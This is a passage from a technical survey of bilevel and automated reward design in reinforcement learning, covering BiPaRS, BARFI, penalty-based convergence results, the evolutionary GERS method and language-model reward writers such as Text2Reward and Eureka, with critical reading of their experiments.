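Judging a reward by its optimal policy removes the short-horizon bias, but it also ignores the learner's limits, which were the main reason for using a separate reward. The approach makes more sense when the inner learner cannot pursue the outer objective directly. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of inverse reinforcement learning, where the outer level optimises for a reward whose optimal policy reproduces an expert's recorded behaviour.

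*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) also differentiates through policy updates, but uses the result to improve a policy rather than the intrinsic reward. Several exploratory policies each train on their own intrinsic reward. The method measures how much environment reward they find and backpropagates through their training to update a base policy. The base policy can learn from successes it would not have reached itself. This helps with the missing outer signal only if at least one exploratory policy finds the environment reward, which depends on the designer supplying suitable intrinsic rewards.

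## Learning how far to trust a supplied shaping reward

An intrinsic reward network is learned from scratch, but a designer usually knows something about the task. For example, anyone who has balanced a broom knows to push towards the side it leans to, and can write a shaping reward for doing so. The designer is less likely to know whether the rewards are the right size, or whether the advice holds in every state. Potential-based shaping keeps the optimal policy the same even if the designer guesses badly, but it doesn't correct the guess. Some bilevel methods therefore keep the designer's reward and learn how much weight to give it.

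### A weight for each state and action

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, take a shaping reward f as given and multiply it by a learned weight z:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + z_φ(s, a) f(s, a)

Here r is the true reward, and φ stands for the parameters of a small neural network that computes the weight. A weight of 1 gives ordinary reward shaping, 0 switches f off, and a negative weight turns a bonus into a penalty. Their method, BiPaRS, solves a bilevel problem:

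outer level: choose φ to maximise the expected return of π_θ, counting r alone

inner level: θ = the policy parameters that maximise the expected return, counting r + z_φ f

A 2019 method had already learned weights for several shaping rewards, but it assumed that all of them were helpful and forced the weights to sum to one. BiPaRS does neither, and its weights can differ from state to state.

The two-armed bandit shows how this can correct for a bad shaping reward. The good arm again gives a true reward of 1 and the bad arm 0, but the designer has mistakenly set f to 2 for the bad arm. With z = 1, the modified rewards are 1 and 2, so the policy starts to learn to pick the bad arm. Suppose z is a single number updated by the one-step meta-gradient, and both step sizes are 1. After five rounds the policy picks the good arm only 34 per cent of the time, but z has fallen to 0.44, which is below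 the 0.5 needed for the modified reward to rank the arms correctly. After ten rounds z is −0.12 and the policy picks each arm half the time. After fifteen, z is −0.54 and the policy picks the good arm 85 per cent of the time.

The value of z keeps falling past zero, because a negative z turns the shaping reward into a penalty on the wrong arm, which also helps the learner. The shaping reward slows the learner at first, but it is still informative because it is reliably wrong. From about the twenty-first round, this learner is ahead of one trained on the true reward alone.

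### Three approximations to the gradient

Hu and colleagues prove that the outer gradient has the form

∇_φ J = E[∇_φ log π_θ(a|s) · Q(s, a)]

where Q(s, a) is the expected true return after taking action a in state s. This is the ordinary policy gradient with φ in place of θ. The proof assumes that the policy varies smoothly with φ, and it leaves open how to compute ∇_φ log π_θ, since φ appears nowhere in an ordinary policy network. The paper offers three approximations.

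Explicit mapping makes the policy depend on φ by giving the network the weights z_φ(s) as an extra input. The chain rule then gives ∇_φ π = ∇_z π · ∇_φ z. This option requires the least computation, which grows only with the number of parameters in φ. It relies on the strong assumption that the network's response to this input can substitute for the effect of training with different weights. Because the weights are themselves a function of the state, a network could learn a perfect policy without using them, and the estimated gradient would then be zero.

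Meta-gradient learning differentiates through one policy update and treats the earlier policy parameters as constant, as LIRPG does:

∇_φ θ' = α Σ_i ∇_θ log π_θ(a_i|s_i) Σ_t γᵗ f(s_t, a_t) ∇_φ z_φ(s_t, a_t)

The inner sum runs over the trajectory that starts with the i-th sampled state and action. The supplied reward f multiplies every term, so the method cannot learn the weight where f is zero. Unlike LIRPG, BiPaRS collects fresh data with the updated policy before changing φ. This takes more experience but avoids estimating both factors of the product from the same lucky samples.

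The incremental version also counts the influence of φ on earlier updates. It stores a matrix h, an estimate of dθ/dφ, and carries it from round to round:

h ← (I + α Σ_i Q̃_i ∇²_θ log π_θ(a_i|s_i)) h + α Σ_i ∇_θ log π_θ(a_i|s_i) ∇_φ Q̃_i

Q̃ is the return under the modified reward. The first term passes the old influence through the latest update, and the second adds the new influence. In effect, this assumes that a change to φ would have shifted all its past values by the same amount. The second derivatives take a lot of computation, which Hu and colleagues say grows with the cube of the number of policy parameters. For Humanoid, the largest of their simulated robots, they used a smaller policy network and dropped the second-derivative term.

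### Helpful, harmful and random advice

The 2020 experiments used PPO as the inner learner. In CartPole, the learner pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on top of it. One version of the task had two possible pushes, and in the other the learner chose the force. The true reward was −1 when the pole fell, ending the episode, and 0 otherwise. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps. Each method trained for 1.2 million steps with 20 random seeds, and every weight started at 1.

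The helpful shaping reward gave the agent 0.1 for pushing towards the side the pole leaned to. With two possible pushes, PPO alone levelled off at 170 steps, while PPO with the shaping reward came close to 200, whether or not it learned the weights. With adjustable forces, the shaping reward made little difference, and its average weight rose from 1 to about 1.5 with the meta-gradient method and 1.8 with the incremental method.

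For the harmful version, Hu and colleagues penalized the learner 0.1 for actions that straightened the pole. Adding this reward directly gave poor results throughout training, and so did a method that converts any reward into a changing potential over states and actions. With adjustable forces, the two meta-gradient methods got close to 180 steps, about the same as PPO without shaping, while explicit mapping reached only 130. With two pushes, the meta-gradient methods did better than unshaped PPO. The learned weights were negative, as in the bandit. New policies trained with these weights from the start learned much faster and ended up better than unshaped PPO.

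Random shaping rewards were harder to deal with than consistently wrong ones, because a consistent mistake can be reversed with little more than a change of sign, while noise needs a separate correction in almost every state. When the shaping rewards were random numbers between −1 and 1, BiPaRS's best results were about 170 steps with adjustable forces and 150 with two pushes. It beat the other shaping methods but did worse than PPO with no shaping. These results only partly support the abstract's claim that the algorithms can "ignore unbeneficial shaping rewards".

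Two details weaken the case for a weight that depends on the state. In the uniformly helpful and uniformly harmful tests, a single learned number performed better than the full weight function and learned faster. Hu and colleagues therefore added a test in which the shaping reward was correct when the pole leaned right and wrong when it leaned left, and the state-dependent weights performed better there. They also set the learning rate for the weights fifty times higher in the harmful and random tests than in the helpful one, explaining that the weights had to move away from 1 quickly. But a designer who knew that would already know that the shaping reward was bad, which the method is supposed to learn.

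In the MuJoCo tests, five simulated robots received a shaping reward for keeping the average torque on their joints below 0.25, which conflicts with moving well. Training took 3.2 million steps, or 4.8 million for Walker2d, with ten seeds. The results are learning curves, with no table of scores. On Hopper, both meta-gradient methods finished far ahead of the alternatives. Their torque first fell and then rose again, so they seem to have relied on the shaping reward until the true return showed that it was harmful. On Swimmer and HalfCheetah, the torque still fell, but more slowly.

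### Differentiating at the end of training

*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) gives the outer level more freedom. Its method, BARFI, learns a reward of the form

r_φ(s, a) = φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) r(s, a) + φ₃(s) f(s, a)

so it can reweight the true reward as well as the designer's, and add a term of its own. It also learns the discount factor that the inner learner uses.

BARFI avoids differentiating through the whole training run by looking only at where the run ends. Let Δ(θ, φ) be the average policy update under the learned reward. Training has converged when Δ = 0. If φ then changes slightly, θ must move just enough to bring Δ back to zero, so

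∂Δ/∂φ + (∂Δ/∂θ)(dθ/dφ) = 0

With A for ∂Δ/∂φ and H for ∂Δ/∂θ, solving for dθ/dφ and applying the chain rule gives

dJ/dφ = −(dJ/dθ) H⁻¹ A

This implicit gradient requires no record of the policy's earlier updates, so memory use does not grow with the length of training. In the bandit with an entropy bonus, at η = 0, A is 0.25 and H is −0.25, so dθ/dη is 1 and the gradient of the true return is 0.25. This matches the value found earlier by solving for the optimal policy directly.

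For a network, H has a row and a column for every policy parameter, and inverting it is out of the question. BARFI uses a series instead. For a number a between 0 and 1,

1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …

and the same holds for a suitably scaled matrix. Each term requires only the product of H with a vector, which automatic differentiation computes cheaply. The experiments stopped at the fifth power. For a = 0.5 that gives 1.97 instead of 2, but for a = 0.01 it gives 5.9 instead of 100. A short series therefore greatly underestimates the effect of φ in directions where the inner objective is nearly flat, which are the directions in which a long training run would move the policy furthest. Cutting the series short is equivalent to differentiating through a few update steps at the solution, so some of the short-horizon bias returns.

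The inner training does not fully converge either. In the reported settings, BARFI updates the policy 15 times between changes to the reward, each time continuing from the previous policy and reusing stored trajectories. According to the paper, the resulting error stays bounded if the policy remains close to the solution.

### What the regularisation is for

The implicit gradient requires an inner solution that changes smoothly with the reward. Without regularisation, the optimal policy usually stays the same under small reward changes and then jumps, as in the bandit without the entropy bonus. BARFI can make the solution change gradually by adding either an entropy bonus or a penalty on the squared size of the policy parameters.

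The outer level has a different problem, which is that many rewards lead to equally good policies. One of them ignores the designer's advice completely and leaves the learner with the sparse reward. BARFI therefore subtracts a penalty proportional to the learned discount factor:

maximise J(θ(φ, γ)) − λγ

With a small γ, the inner learner gives little weight to future rewards, so it can find a good policy only if the reward for each action already reflects that action's consequences. A penalty for sparsity would not ensure this, because a reward of −1 in every state except the goal is dense but does not indicate where the goal is.

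### Where potential-based shaping failed

The paper compares BARFI with two simpler uses of the designer's reward, adding it directly to the task reward and treating it as a potential. In CartPole, where the maximum score was 500, one version of the designer's reward gave 5 for matching a well-tuned controller and −1 for departing from it, and another swapped these values. In MountainCar, the learner must rock an underpowered car up a hill and receives a reward of 1 at the top. The designer's reward was either for pushing in the direction of travel, which is a good strategy, or for speed, which is only loosely related to success.

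| Designer's reward | BARFI | Added directly | Used as a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, good controller | 487.2 | 498.9 | 9.0 |
| CartPole, reversed | 475.5 | 9.0 | 500 |
| MountainCar, push with the motion | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| MountainCar, speed | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

BARFI is the only method that does well in every row, although adding good advice directly worked slightly better in CartPole. Potential-based shaping, shown in the last column, failed completely in three of the four settings and succeeded only in CartPole with bad advice. This is surprising because potential-based shaping is supposed to be safe.

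Two of the failures occurred because the potential depended on the action, and the theorem covers only potentials over states. The telescoping sum still applies, so the shaped return after taking action a in state s is the true return minus Φ(s, a), which now differs between actions. With the good controller as Φ, the shaping subtracts 5 from the return of each recommended action and adds 1 to the return of the other, so it discourages the actions the designer wanted. Reversing the advice makes the shaping encourage those actions. In MountainCar, the shaping subtracts 1 from the return of each good push, which is as much as the total reward for the task.

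Speed depends only on the state, so the theorem does apply to the last row. The paper proves that potential-based shaping leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged, because it only subtracts a state-dependent constant from the return. On average, then, the learner is no better off than with the sparse reward, and noise may make it worse off. Suppose every action from some state currently leads to a return of 0.1, and the designer has set Φ to the optimal value, 1. The learner then multiplies its update by −0.9 instead of 0.1, which makes the variance 81 times as large. The comparison has no learner trained on the sparse reward alone, so it can't show whether the shaping did harm in this setting or simply failed to help.

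Elsewhere the learned weights were easy to interpret. In a grid world with a reward of 100 at the goal, the designer had added a reward of 50 for entering a state in the centre. A learner trained on the sum of the two rewards kept circling the centre, while BARFI learned to penalise that state. In another grid, the shaping reward was wrong near the start and right near the goal, and BARFI cancelled it only near the start.

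The evidence from larger problems is more limited. On HalfCheetah, the supplied reward was a penalty for using torque. All methods learned with the standard penalty, but when it was four times as large, only BARFI and a variant that differentiates through the full training path made progress. The policy was a neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units, but the learned reward had only two adjustable parameters, a constant and the weight of the torque penalty, and the discount factor stayed fixed. This test shows that the gradient works with a neural policy, but not that the method can learn a detailed reward for one. All the examples with state-dependent weights used linear functions of hand-chosen features.

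### What the convergence theorems cover

Neither set of experiments comes with a proof that the outer search will converge to a good reward. Theorists have since worked on that question, mostly in simpler settings. The main obstacle is estimating the matrix H. In reinforcement learning, this requires either a model of the environment or a very large number of trajectories, as Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*.

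Penalty methods avoid H and need no second derivatives. They drop the requirement that the policy be optimal for the learned reward, and instead subtract w times the policy's shortfall on that reward from the objective. In the bandit with the entropy bonus, this means training one policy on the learned reward and a second on the learned reward plus 1/w of the true reward. The gradient with respect to η is w times the difference between their probabilities of picking the good arm. At η = 0 and w = 10, the two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.52498, so the estimated gradient is 0.2498, close to the exact 0.25. A larger w makes the estimate more accurate, but it also multiplies the sampling noise in the two probabilities.

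Early proofs for penalty methods, from 2023, assumed that the inner problem had a single well-shaped optimum or at least satisfied the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient can be small only when the objective is near its best value. Policy optimisation does not generally meet this condition. In the plain bandit, for example, a policy that almost never picks the good arm has a tiny gradient and a very poor return. Shen and colleagues in 2024, and Yang and colleagues and Gaur and colleagues in 2025, addressed this by adding a fixed entropy bonus, which restores a form of the condition, although the problem remains non-convex. Their results therefore apply to the regularised problem, whose best reward may be a poor one for the original task. According to Zeng and colleagues, these algorithms also solve the inner problem afresh for each outer step, to a precision that the user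 must fix in advance.

Zeng and colleagues update the reward, the policy and the value estimates together, at different speeds, while shrinking the entropy bonus towards zero. They prove that as the bonus shrinks, the inner solution approaches the most random of the optimal policies. This determines which policy the outer level should score when several are optimal. Their main theorem is that the algorithm converges to a stationary point of the original, unregularised problem. They describe it as the first algorithm with such a guarantee.

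The guarantee is weak. A stationary point is a reward that no small change would improve to first order, but it may still be a poor one. The bound on the number of samples grows as ε⁻¹⁰, where ε is the largest squared gradient size allowed, so making ε ten times smaller multiplies the bound by ten billion. With a fixed entropy bonus, the bound grows as ε⁻³, so the same change multiplies it by a thousand. These are upper bounds, so actual runs may need far fewer samples.

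The assumptions matter more for reward shaping. The states and actions must be finite, and the policy is a table with separate probabilities for each state, whereas a neural network shares its parameters across states. Every state must also have some chance of being the starting state, and under any policy the process must keep returning to every state. In the corridor, some episodes would then begin right next to the goal. A learner with such starting points hardly needs shaping, so the theorem's assumptions exclude the exploration problem that makes sparse rewards difficult.

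### Scoring the reward on other environments

An outer search that uses only scores doesn't need H, convexity or even a differentiable learner. Hu and colleagues describe the closest relative of BiPaRS as a 2019 system that played capture-the-flag in the video game Quake III. That system tuned the rewards for in-game events by evolving a population of players. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of search for a different goal, a policy that still works when the physics of the environment changes.

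The GERS method trains policies in one environment and scores them in others. The designer sees everything that happens in the training environment but receives only a total score from the validation environments. The paper's example is a program that looks for security holes. It can train on a developer's test network, but a client who lets it run on a private copy of a live system may be willing to share only the result.

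The shaping reward is a weighted sum of the normalised state and action variables, and the search tunes the weights with CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary method. CMA-ES draws a batch of candidates from a normal distribution, ranks them by score, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. GERS works as follows:

1. Train a policy with PPO for 30 million steps on the unshaped reward.
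2. Draw 60 candidate sets of weights.
3. For each candidate, continue training from the current policy for 81,920 steps with the shaped reward.
4. Score each resulting policy on the unshaped reward, over four episodes in each of 25 validation environments.
5. Update the search distribution, keep the policy with the highest score, and return to step 2, for up to 100 generations.

The final policy has trained for about 38 million steps, but a full search uses roughly 490 million on top of the initial training. The search is practical mainly because the candidates in a generation can train in parallel.

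Scoring policies outside the training environment can change which policy the shaping reward should encourage. Suppose a robot can run fast, which earns 10 on a normal floor and 0 on a slippery one, or walk carefully, which earns 8 on both. If the robot trains on a normal floor and the search scores policies there too, discouraging running would only lower the score. But if half of the validation floors are slippery, running averages 5 and walking still earns 8. The search will then favour a reward that penalises running by more than 2, although this makes the policy worse in training. BiPaRS and BARFI score policies in the training environment, so their learned rewards can help a learner reach the best policy for that environment, but the scoring doesn't favour steering it towards a different one. For GERS, policy invariance would be a drawback, because a potential-based reward leaves running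 optimal in training.

Usaratniwart and colleagues tested this on four MuJoCo tasks. They varied two physical properties, such as torso mass and floor friction, from 0.1 to 3 times their normal values. Domain randomisation, the usual remedy, trains directly on many variants, so it had full access to the 25 environments that GERS could use only for scores. The table gives average returns in 100 new environments over five runs.

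| Task | PPO in one environment | Domain randomisation | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

GERS beat plain PPO on every task and did about as well as domain randomisation overall. Scores in the validation and test environments rose together, so the search does not seem to have overfitted to its 25 validation environments. Policies performed fairly well when one of the two properties was outside the range used in the search, but not when both were.

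None of the differences is statistically significant after correction for eight comparisons, which required a p-value below 0.00625. But with five runs on each side, the smallest p-value this test can give is 0.0079, so no result could have passed. GERS had this minimum p-value against PPO on InvertedPendulum and Hopper, which means that every GERS run beat every PPO run on those two tasks.

The more serious doubt is whether the shaping caused the gains. In each generation GERS picks the best of 60 policies by their validation scores, and repeating this selection up to a hundred times could improve generalisation even if every candidate trained on the unshaped reward. CMA-ES also never settled on a set of weights. Usaratniwart and colleagues attribute this mainly to the short training runs, which give unreliable rankings, but it could also happen if the weights made little difference. They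 acknowledge that a control run with the unshaped reward would separate the effect of shaping from that of selection, but they leave this and tests on sparse rewards to future work.

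## Eureka: a language model writes and revises reward code

GERS could only set the weights in a formula that its designers had written, and earlier automated searches had much the same limit. Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010) searched for rewards with genetic programming, which mutates and recombines small expressions. *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (Chiang, Faust and colleagues, 2018) tuned rewards for robot navigation. Its robots followed paths well only after the search could also adjust the spacing and radius of the waypoints. Training 1,000 agents took 12 days. *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) also used an evolutionary search. According to *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), all three searches were specific to particular tasks and explored only parameters within a template that people had supplied.

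A template keeps the search small but limits it to the terms the template contains. A language model can add new terms because it writes code and has some general knowledge of what a task such as opening a drawer involves.

### Language to Rewards

The first of three 2023 systems kept the template and used the language model to fill it in. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave the reward a fixed form:

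R(s, a) = −Σ wᵢ nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Each rᵢ is the difference between a quantity and its target ψᵢ, nᵢ turns that difference into a penalty that is smallest when the difference is zero, and wᵢ is a weight. If a robot should raise its body to a certain height, rᵢ is the current height minus the target height. People wrote the terms in advance, and GPT-4 chose which ones to use and set their targets and weights.

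GPT-4 first described the motion in English by completing a form, then turned the description into function calls. Without the English description, it often rewarded an open drawer but left out the term for moving the hand to the handle, which a learner needs most at the start.

Yu and colleagues used a planner instead of training a policy. At every step, the planner looked for the sequence of actions with the highest reward over a short horizon, carried out the first action and planned again. A user could therefore watch the result at once and correct it in words, and four instructions were enough to make a simulated four-legged robot stand up and moonwalk. The system reliably handled 90 per cent of 17 tasks with this robot and a simulated arm and hand, compared with 50 per cent for a baseline in which the model combined ready-made movements. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed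 terms made the system more stable but less flexible, since the reward could not, for example, change over time.

### Text2Reward

In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) removed the template and had GPT-4 write the whole reward as a Python program. A program can contain conditions, so it can reward the hand for approaching a cube until the hand is close, then for grasping the cube, and then for lifting it. The prompt contained a one-sentence goal, a compact description of the environment as Python classes, and a list of useful functions. One version also added to the prompt the reward code for the most similar task in a library. The system ran each program and sent error messages back to GPT-4, which cut the error rate from 10 per cent to nearly zero.

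Apart from these repairs, the language model wrote each reward in one attempt, with no feedback from training. On 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks, the generated rewards did about as well as rewards written by experts, or better. On four of those tasks, they led to higher final success or faster learning. Xie and colleagues had tuned the learning algorithm for the expert rewards and kept those settings, so the comparison, if anything, favored the experts. But one of the wins is less impressive because the generated code for opening a door made the task easier to learn by leaving out the expert's final stage, in which the robot steadies the door.

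Text2Reward also tested six new movements, including a backflip for a one-legged robot. These had no task metric, so its authors watched 100 attempts at each and agreed on which had succeeded. The success rates were between 94 and 100 per cent.

When the first program failed, a person could watch a video of the trained policy and comment on it. On a task that required stacking one cube on another, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly one when the prompt for the first program included an example. Programs written without an example improved less. The authors wrote the comments after looking only at the videos and learning curves. A person could also use comments to clarify an instruction. For example, a four-legged robot told to lie down ended up the wrong way round, and a one-sentence comment corrected it.

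### Eureka's loop

Text2Reward needs a person to watch every trained policy. Ma and colleagues automated this step by scoring the policies with the task metric F. They take their problem from Singh, Lewis and Barto, with programs as the space of candidate rewards. Each round of Eureka has six steps:

1. Give GPT-4 a description of the task, the source code that defines the simulator's state and action variables, and some general advice on writing rewards.
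2. Sample 16 reward programs independently.
3. Train a policy with PPO on each program that runs.
4. Score each policy on F and pick the program with the highest score.
5. Summarise that program's training in text, listing F and the value of each reward term at regular checkpoints.
6. Add the program and its summary to the prompt, ask for an improved version, and return to step 2.

A search lasts five rounds of up to 16 candidates each, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, for up to 400 candidates per task. Over their 29 tasks, that is up to 11,600 training runs. This was practical because the Isaac Gym simulator runs on graphics processors and can make policy learning up to a thousand times faster. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 processors. Later search methods try to use fewer runs.

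Sampling 16 programs at a time also guards against faulty code. If half of all programs crashed, all 16 would crash in only about one round in 65,000. In the experiments, at least one program ran in the first round in every environment.

Like GERS, Eureka needs only scores, not derivatives. It can also start before any policy has succeeded, when a meta-gradient would be zero. If the task is to open a door, GPT-4 can still write a first reward for moving the hand towards the handle, because it learned from its training text that handles are used to open doors.

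Step 5 includes the summary because a low F does not show which part of the reward is at fault. The prompt instructs GPT-4 to return every term separately so that the system can track it. The prompt also gives rules of thumb. GPT-4 should rewrite the whole reward if success is always near zero. It should rescale, rewrite or drop a term that hardly changes during training, and shrink a term that is far larger than the others.

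The only earlier attempt Eureka shows GPT-4 is the best program from the previous round, along with its summary. GPT-4 revises that program even if an older one scored higher, but Eureka saves the best program overall and returns it at the end.

### A reward program and its revision

In one of the published examples, a simulated five-fingered hand must turn an object to a target orientation. As soon as it succeeds, the simulator sets a new target, and F counts the successes in a row. The winning program of the first round had a single term. Written a little more simply than in the code, it was

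reward = exp(−10(1 − m))

The simulator represents an orientation by four numbers, and m is the sum of the products of the object's numbers and the target's corresponding numbers. For a perfect match, m and the reward are both 1. m falls to 0 when the object is half a turn away, and the reward falls to 0.37 when the object is about 50 degrees off.

This policy scored 9.29. According to the summary, the average reward rose from 0.03 to 0.31 by the second checkpoint and then stayed between 0.30 and 0.34, while the number of successes kept climbing, from 0.83 to 8.83. By the prompt's rule of thumb, GPT-4 should have changed a term this flat, but it described the term as mostly adequate and kept it. That was reasonable, because every success brings a new target, which lowers the reward again.

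GPT-4 then added a term "to reinforce stable spinning behavior". With ω for the object's speed of rotation, the new program subtracts

exp(−10(ω − 5)) if ω is above 5, and 0 otherwise

The score rose by 12 per cent, to 10.43. But the penalty does not match GPT-4's description. It is close to 1 just above the threshold, 0.37 at a speed of 5.1, and less than 0.01 at 5.5, so a fast-spinning object incurs almost no penalty. The gain may have little to do with the new term, because each score at this stage came from a single training run, and the best of 16 noisy runs will often beat the previous winner by luck.

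Both programs also have the same fault as the bonus in the corridor. F counts a success when the object is within 0.1 radians of the target. A hand that held the object 0.11 radians away would earn about 0.985 at every step indefinitely, while a hand that reaches the target has to start again on a new one, so the best policy for this reward never quite reaches the target. PPO did not find that policy, as the average of 0.32 shows, so the reward was good as measured by F. The same program might fail with a better learner or a longer training run.

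The summary was more clearly useful for a humanoid that had to run as fast as possible. Its reward was the exponential of its speed plus the exponential of its torso height. By the last checkpoint, the speed term had reached 204, while the height term had stayed near 3.3. GPT-4 divided the speed by 5 before taking the exponential, which reduced the speed term from 204 to about 2.9 at the same speed. It also rescaled the height and added a penalty for energy use. The score rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

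### Results on 29 tasks

Ma and colleagues used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results are weak evidence of what current models could do. Nine of the tasks came with Isaac Gym and ranged from balancing a pole to running. The other 20 required two simulated hands to work together, for example to pour from a kettle or throw an object from one hand to the other. F essentially records success or failure on these 20 tasks. On several of the Isaac Gym tasks, F is already dense, measuring for example the humanoid's forward progress at each step or a drone's distance from its target, so not every task tested sparse rewards.

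According to the abstract, Eureka outperformed expert rewards on 83 per cent of the 29 tasks. These 24 tasks are all nine from Isaac Gym and 15 of the two-handed ones, but they include some on which Eureka only matched the expert reward.

The average normalised improvement was 52 per cent. For each task, the normalised score is

(Eureka's F − F after training on F itself) / |human reward's F − F after training on F itself|

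so 1 means level with the human reward. A few scores were enormous. One reward for opening a cabinet scored 11.98. Ma and colleagues therefore limited every score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. Even so, a minority of tasks could account for the average. Eight tasks at the upper limit and 21 exactly level with the human reward would give an improvement of 55 per cent.

Eureka's lead was largest on the complicated tasks. A version of Language to Rewards did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole but much worse on the others, even though Ma and colleagues had built its reward terms from parts of the human-written rewards where they could. Eureka was already ahead after one round, when each method had tried 16 programs.

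However, GPT-4's first-round programs did worse on average than the human rewards, which Eureka overtook only in later rounds. To test whether the improvement came from revision or just from more attempts, Ma and colleagues compared the best of 32 first-round programs with the result of two rounds of 16. The two rounds did better on both sets of tasks. This is good evidence that revision helps at a budget of 32 programs, but it doesn't show how 80 first attempts would compare with a full five-round search.

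Another experiment removed the training summary, so GPT-4 saw only the values of F. The average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6 per cent, with larger losses on the harder tasks. This experiment averaged the scores of the separate searches, whereas the other results used only the best search. Replacing GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 also lowered performance, but the rewards still matched or beat the human-written ones on most of the tasks.

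### Pen spinning

Eureka's most widely shown result is a simulated hand that spins a pen between its fingers. Eureka wrote a reward for turning the pen to a given orientation, and Ma and colleagues used it in a curriculum, training the hand in two stages of increasing difficulty. The hand first practised turning the pen to random orientations, then trained with the same reward on a fixed series of orientations that make up a spin when repeated in order. After both stages, it could spin the pen many times in a row. Hands trained on only one of the two stages could not complete a single spin.

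All three hands used Eureka's reward, so the comparison tests the curriculum. Ma and colleagues present pen spinning as a task that manual reward design could not solve before, but in this experiment they did not test a human-written reward with the same two stages.

### Rewards that look unlike human ones

To check whether GPT-4 had merely reworded familiar rewards, Ma and colleagues computed both Eureka's reward and the human reward for every transition from a training run. On the Isaac Gym tasks, the two were mostly weakly correlated, and the correlation tended to be lower on harder tasks. In a few cases it was negative, even though Eureka's reward did much better. The cabinet reward that scored 11.98 had a correlation of −0.30 with the human one.

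So the programs were not copies. But two rewards with a low correlation can still favour the same behaviour. If the three cells of the corridor have potentials of 0, 1 and 2, and the goal has potential 0, then the rewards for the three steps to the goal, including shaping, are 0.9, 0.8 and −1. The original rewards are 0, 0 and 1. The correlation is almost exactly −1, but both rewards have the same optimal policies.

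Ma and colleagues take the negative correlations as a sign that Eureka can discover design principles that run counter to human intuition. One of their examples suggests a duller explanation. It is another reward for turning an object in the hand, with a correlation of −0.26 and a score 45 per cent above the human reward's. Its rotation term is

exp(−0.5 × min(m, 1 − m))

This term is 1 for a perfect match (m = 1), drops to 0.78 at m = 0.5, then rises to 1 when the object is half a turn away (m = 0) and to 1.65 at m = −1. Reversing the signs of all four numbers leaves an orientation unchanged, so m = −1 is also a perfect match, and the highest reward does go to a correctly turned object. According to a comment in the code, the minimum keeps the distance between 0 and 1, but it does not. This looks more like a mistake that happened to work than a new principle, and Eureka kept it because F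 was high.

### What the comparison with human rewards measures

Eureka uses F both to select rewards and to report results. This is legitimate for a reward design problem, because the stated goal is a high F. Ma and colleagues also trained five new policies on each final reward and averaged their scores, so a single lucky candidate run does not directly inflate the reported results. But the comparison doesn't measure anything that F leaves out.

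The larger problem is that the human rewards did not go through the same search. If GPT-4 and the experts wrote rewards with the same average quality and spread, the best of 400 independent programs would beat a single human one 400 times out of 401. The real situation is less extreme because Eureka's later programs depend on its earlier ones, and the experts had presumably made several attempts too. Ma and colleagues point to a human reward full of disabled lines of code as a sign of trial and error, but how much effort went into each human reward is unknown.

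In another experiment, on several two-handed tasks, Eureka started from the human reward instead of from scratch. The resulting reward beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka on every task tested. In the kettle task, the human reward gave a success rate of 11 per cent, and the best program after one round of revision gave 91 per cent. Both programs use the distance from each hand to its handle and the distance from the spout to the bucket, and the revision mainly changed the weights. The spout's distance counted twice as much as a hand's distance in the human reward, and more than 30 times as much in the revised one.

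Ma and colleagues conclude that people usually know which variables matter but are worse at turning them into a reward. That seems plausible, but the human reward was also a weak baseline if one round of changes to the weights can raise success from 11 to 91 per cent. A fairer baseline would have been the human reward with its weights tuned over a few hundred training runs.

The revisions in this experiment did not always work for the reasons GPT-4 gave. In a task that involves catching an object, GPT-4 proposed making the reward more sensitive to rotation. It changed the human reward, exp(−10d − 0.2ρ), to exp(−12.5d − 0.1ρ), where d is the object's distance from its goal and ρ is its rotation error. This halved the weight of rotation. Success still rose from 33 to 64 per cent, and F for this task depends only on distance. It is therefore worth checking the formula to see what a generated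 reward does, because the explanation beside it may be wrong.

The reported scores are also averages of peaks. Ma and colleagues took the highest F among ten checkpoints in each of the five final training runs, then averaged the five values. They did this for all methods, but it overstates performance more when training is unstable. In the catching task, the 33 per cent success reported for the human reward was the highest value during training, and success had fallen to 3 per cent by the last checkpoint. On the two-handed tasks, progress was on average less smooth with Eureka's rewards than with human ones, so using peaks may have helped Eureka more.

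Other parts of the protocol worked against Eureka. Its policies trained with PPO settings that the benchmark designers had tuned for the human rewards, and Ma and colleagues suggest that this explains the less smooth progress. The human rewards came from the researchers who had designed the tasks, and GPT-4 did not see them in the main experiment. The model is also unlikely to have memorised them, because both sets of tasks appeared around or after September 2021, when its training data ended.

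On the two-handed tasks, the advantage was statistically significant over 100 training runs per method. These runs repeated only the policy training, with one final reward per task, so they don't measure how much the result would vary if someone repeated the whole Eureka search.

Given several hundred scored training runs per task, Eureka usually found a reward that scored at least as well on F as the published one, even though the learner had been tuned for the published one. That result is useful to an engineer with a fast simulator and a good F. The experiment did not test whether GPT-4 designs rewards better than an expert with the same number of trials.

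### When people disagree with F

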